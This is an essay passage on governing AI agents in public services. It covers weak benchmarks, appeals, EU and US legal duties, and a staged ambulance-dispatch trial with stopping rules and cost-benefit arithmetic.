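A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues found few benchmarks that could help officials choose a safe agent. They screened about 1,300 papers and identified 518 benchmarks for agents. They looked for realistic tasks that are relevant to government and depend on one another as they do in an office, and for figures on cost and fairness. Only eight benchmarks met all the criteria for tasks, and none of those reported both cost and fairness. Of the 518, only 1.9 percent reported anything on fairness. The counts are approximate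 because a language model did most of the sorting, but it was generally more lenient than the human reviewers.

Errors accumulate when tasks are connected. An agent that gets each of five steps right 95 percent of the time will get all five right in about 77 percent of cases, if its errors are independent. A system's score also doesn't account for how staff will use it. In the food-stamp experiment, staff using a nearly perfect chatbot gave answers that were 76 percent right. *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers tended to use a version of that chatbot less over time during a 14-week field pilot.

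### Appeals that reach everyone

Green points out that appeals put the burden on people the system has already harmed. If a faulty rule cuts off payments to 10,000 families and a tenth of them appeal, 9,000 families will still go without payments even if every appeal succeeds.

Two changes would help. The first is to keep paying until the agency has heard the person's side. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off someone's welfare. This costs money because some people go on receiving benefits they aren't entitled to. The second is to treat a successful appeal as evidence about a rule. If averaging was wrong for one Australian, the department should have stopped every debt that relied on it. Random audits can find such errors even if nobody complains, and government teams already audit unemployment decisions every quarter.

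Quick reversal has more support from examples than from experiments. England abandoned its algorithmic exam grades in four days, while Robodebt lasted for years. But a student's grade is easier to correct than the harm from a wrongful debt, since a refund can't restore a home that someone lost in the meantime.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats many government uses of AI as high-risk, including systems that help decide who gets public benefits or that dispatch ambulances or fire engines. Before using one, a public body will have to assess its effects on people's rights and register it in a public or restricted EU database. The body will also have to appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation.

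Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, an amending regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and dispatch, and to August 2028 for other high-risk systems. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI was not postponed and has applied since August 2, 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes largely cosmetic and says the EU mainly gave itself more time.

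Under the Act, overseers should be aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output. The experiments give little reason to think that awareness is enough. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues tested followed their AI even though they knew it used gender and nationality.

In the United States, the main rules for federal agencies' use of AI are in the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025. For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system beforehand, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The office does not appear to have replaced the memorandum, but a later administration can withdraw it, and it doesn't bind states or cities.

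British government policy requires central government departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with the public directly. The requirement is not statutory and has exemptions. People can learn from such a register that a tool exists, which Robodebt's victims would have found useful, but not whether it works.

### A plan for moving ambulances

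Suppose a city with 40 ambulances and 48,000 urgent calls a year wants an AI agent to propose where the ambulances should wait. A careful plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Proxy | Average time from an urgent call to an ambulance's arrival |
| Check measures | Share of urgent calls waiting over 12 minutes, by district; survival after cardiac arrest; number of calls; crews' missed breaks |
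| Limit | No more than four ambulances away from their present stations |
| First three months | The agent only makes proposals, and planners test its predictions against real trips |
| Next twelve months | Each week, a lottery decides whether the city uses the agent's plan or the old one |
| Stopping rule | The old plan returns if the share of late arrivals is 2 points higher under the agent's plan for two months in a row |
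| Control | The city auditor, not the agent or its supplier, collects the data and applies the rule |

The whole city switches together because moving ambulances between districts would distort a comparison of those districts. If the agent moves an ambulance from one district to another, arrivals might become 40 seconds slower in the district it leaves and 40 seconds faster in the district it enters. A trial comparing the two would show an 80-second improvement, although the city as a whole had gained nothing.

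Suppose that 8 percent of urgent calls normally wait more than 12 minutes. With 2,000 calls a month under each plan, chance alone would produce a gap of up to about 1.7 percentage points in most months. If the plans were equally good, a rule that stopped the trial after a single month above 2 points would still give a false alarm in about one year out of nine. Requiring two months in a row would nearly eliminate false alarms, but it would allow a second month of harm if the agent's plan were worse. The uncertainty would be somewhat greater than these figures suggest, because a storm or a flu outbreak affects all the calls in a week.

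Harm to a single neighborhood is harder to detect. If the city has 12 equal districts, the monthly margin within each is about 6 points, and it takes a full year of data to reduce that to 1.7 points. The plan therefore also needs a limit on how far the agent can move ambulances.

Survival is the outcome people care about most, but it can't be the stopping rule. If 10 percent of patients survive a cardiac arrest, a trial would need about 3,200 patients under each plan to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 8 percent. A city with 600 cases a year would need more than ten years to reach that number. Several cities could pool their results to shorten the trial. Each should still record survival in case the effect is much larger than expected.

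The same design would be weaker for fire engines. If slow responses lead to more fires over several years, as critics of the New York closings believe, switching plans every week would hide the effect, because damage from earlier weeks would carry over into later ones. An agent could still propose temporary moves, but elected officials should continue to decide on permanent closings, and they would need evidence from longer comparisons between neighborhoods.

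### What caution costs

Delay also harms people. Suppose the agent's plan would save ten lives a year. If the city gets no benefit for the first three months and half the benefit for the next twelve, about 7.5 people would die whom immediate full adoption would have saved.

Whether the trial is worth that loss depends on how likely the plan is to do harm and how long the harm would go unnoticed. Suppose the plan has an 80 percent chance of saving ten lives a year and a 20 percent chance of causing ten extra deaths a year. The trial would expose a harmful plan after at most five extra deaths. If the city adopted the plan at once and took five years to discover the harm, there would be 50.

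| Time to discover harm without a trial | Expected lives saved by the trial | Expected lives lost to delay |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 0.2 × (50 − 5) = 9 | 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 |
| Two years | 0.2 × (20 − 5) = 3 | 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 |

The trial is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second, so a city that already measures results well has less need for a long trial.

Existing systems can also be bad enough to change whether a safeguard is worth having, because a safeguard that holds back a better system leaves people in the current one. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 44 percent of food-stamp denials in the United States are incorrect. As of 2017, injured veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a decision on a disability appeal, and about 7 percent of them died waiting.

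The ambulance plan could reduce this drawback by adding a rule for early success. If late arrivals are 2 points lower under the agent's plan for two months in a row, the city could use the agent's plan three weeks out of four and the old plan in the fourth for comparison.
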